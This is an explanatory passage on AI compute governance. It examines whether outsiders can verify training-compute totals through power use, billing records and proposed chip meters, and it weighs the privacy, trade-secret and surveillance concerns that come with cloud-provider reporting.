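### Whether anyone can verify the totals

Outsiders can use the Commission's hardware formula to estimate how much computation a data centre can perform, taking the number of chips from purchase records and their peak speed from the manufacturer. They can also estimate the number of chips from power use. If a site draws 45 megawatts and each H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site has about 30,000 chips. Over 90 days, those chips would perform 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP at an average of 30 percent of their peak speed, or 1.15 × 10^26 at 50 percent. An outsider who does not know the chips' average speed therefore cannot tell whether the site has crossed the American threshold,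 even if all the chips worked on one model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assessed 20 technical methods in April 2026, rates power monitoring as ready for this kind of rough check. Electricity meters already record a site's consumption, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. But power use alone cannot show whether a site is training AI or running, say, a climate simulation, and no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. The paper also rates providers' billing records as usable now, although they don't cover a developer's own chips or add up a customer's use across several providers. Software that recognises training works when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide their training.

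The most direct method would be a meter inside the chip. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults and would not satisfy an inspector who distrusted the chip's owner. The paper cites a proposal for tamper-resistant circuits that would occupy less than 1 percent of the chip. It also cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that enough data centres would have them four years after that. Even if work had begun in April 2026, such meters would not be widespread before late 2031.

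*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a proposal that would let an auditor check whether chips are in use without learning anything about the computation. The auditor sends a coded question to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be being used for an unreported training run.

A cloud provider can currently check an upper limit on how much computing a customer did with rented chips. Nobody can independently confirm the exact total used for one model, and checking is hardest when the developer owns the chips. A notification duty can work without that total, because officials mainly need to know that a company had the means to cross the threshold and has not filed. They can then demand its records.

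### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

In response to privacy objections, Heim and colleagues say that providers would mostly use information they already collect, and would not look at the customer's code or data. Under their proposal, providers would check only a few companies running extremely expensive jobs, and would tell the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They accept that very detailed measurements of chip activity could reveal something about the customer's data. That risk would be lower if the checks started with billing records and went further only when something in those records needed explaining.

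Developers have reason to worry about trade secrets, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own AI models as well as renting out chips. A customer that explains a large job to one of them may be telling a competitor when its next model is due. The provider already knows the size of the order but doesn't need to know its purpose, so the customer could explain the job to the authority and give the provider only the authority's receipt.

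Secrets are harder to keep when providers have to pool their records to find a customer that uses several of them. Competition law may also restrict this sharing. Egan and Heim want the US antitrust authorities to publish guidance, and they mention a cryptographic technique that would let two providers identify their shared customers without showing each other their full customer lists.

Foreign customers may fear that the reports would help the American government spy on them. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the government used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report a customer to its own government, if that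 government is an ally and agrees to share some of the information.

In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department responded to similar concerns that privacy law either did not protect the information it wanted or allowed exceptions for it. That response would not have reassured foreign customers who wanted only to rent a small server, because the proposal required providers to identify them too. Lord Sumner had made the same complaint on behalf of small shopkeepers. The complaint is much weaker against a report on a company renting $70 million of computation.
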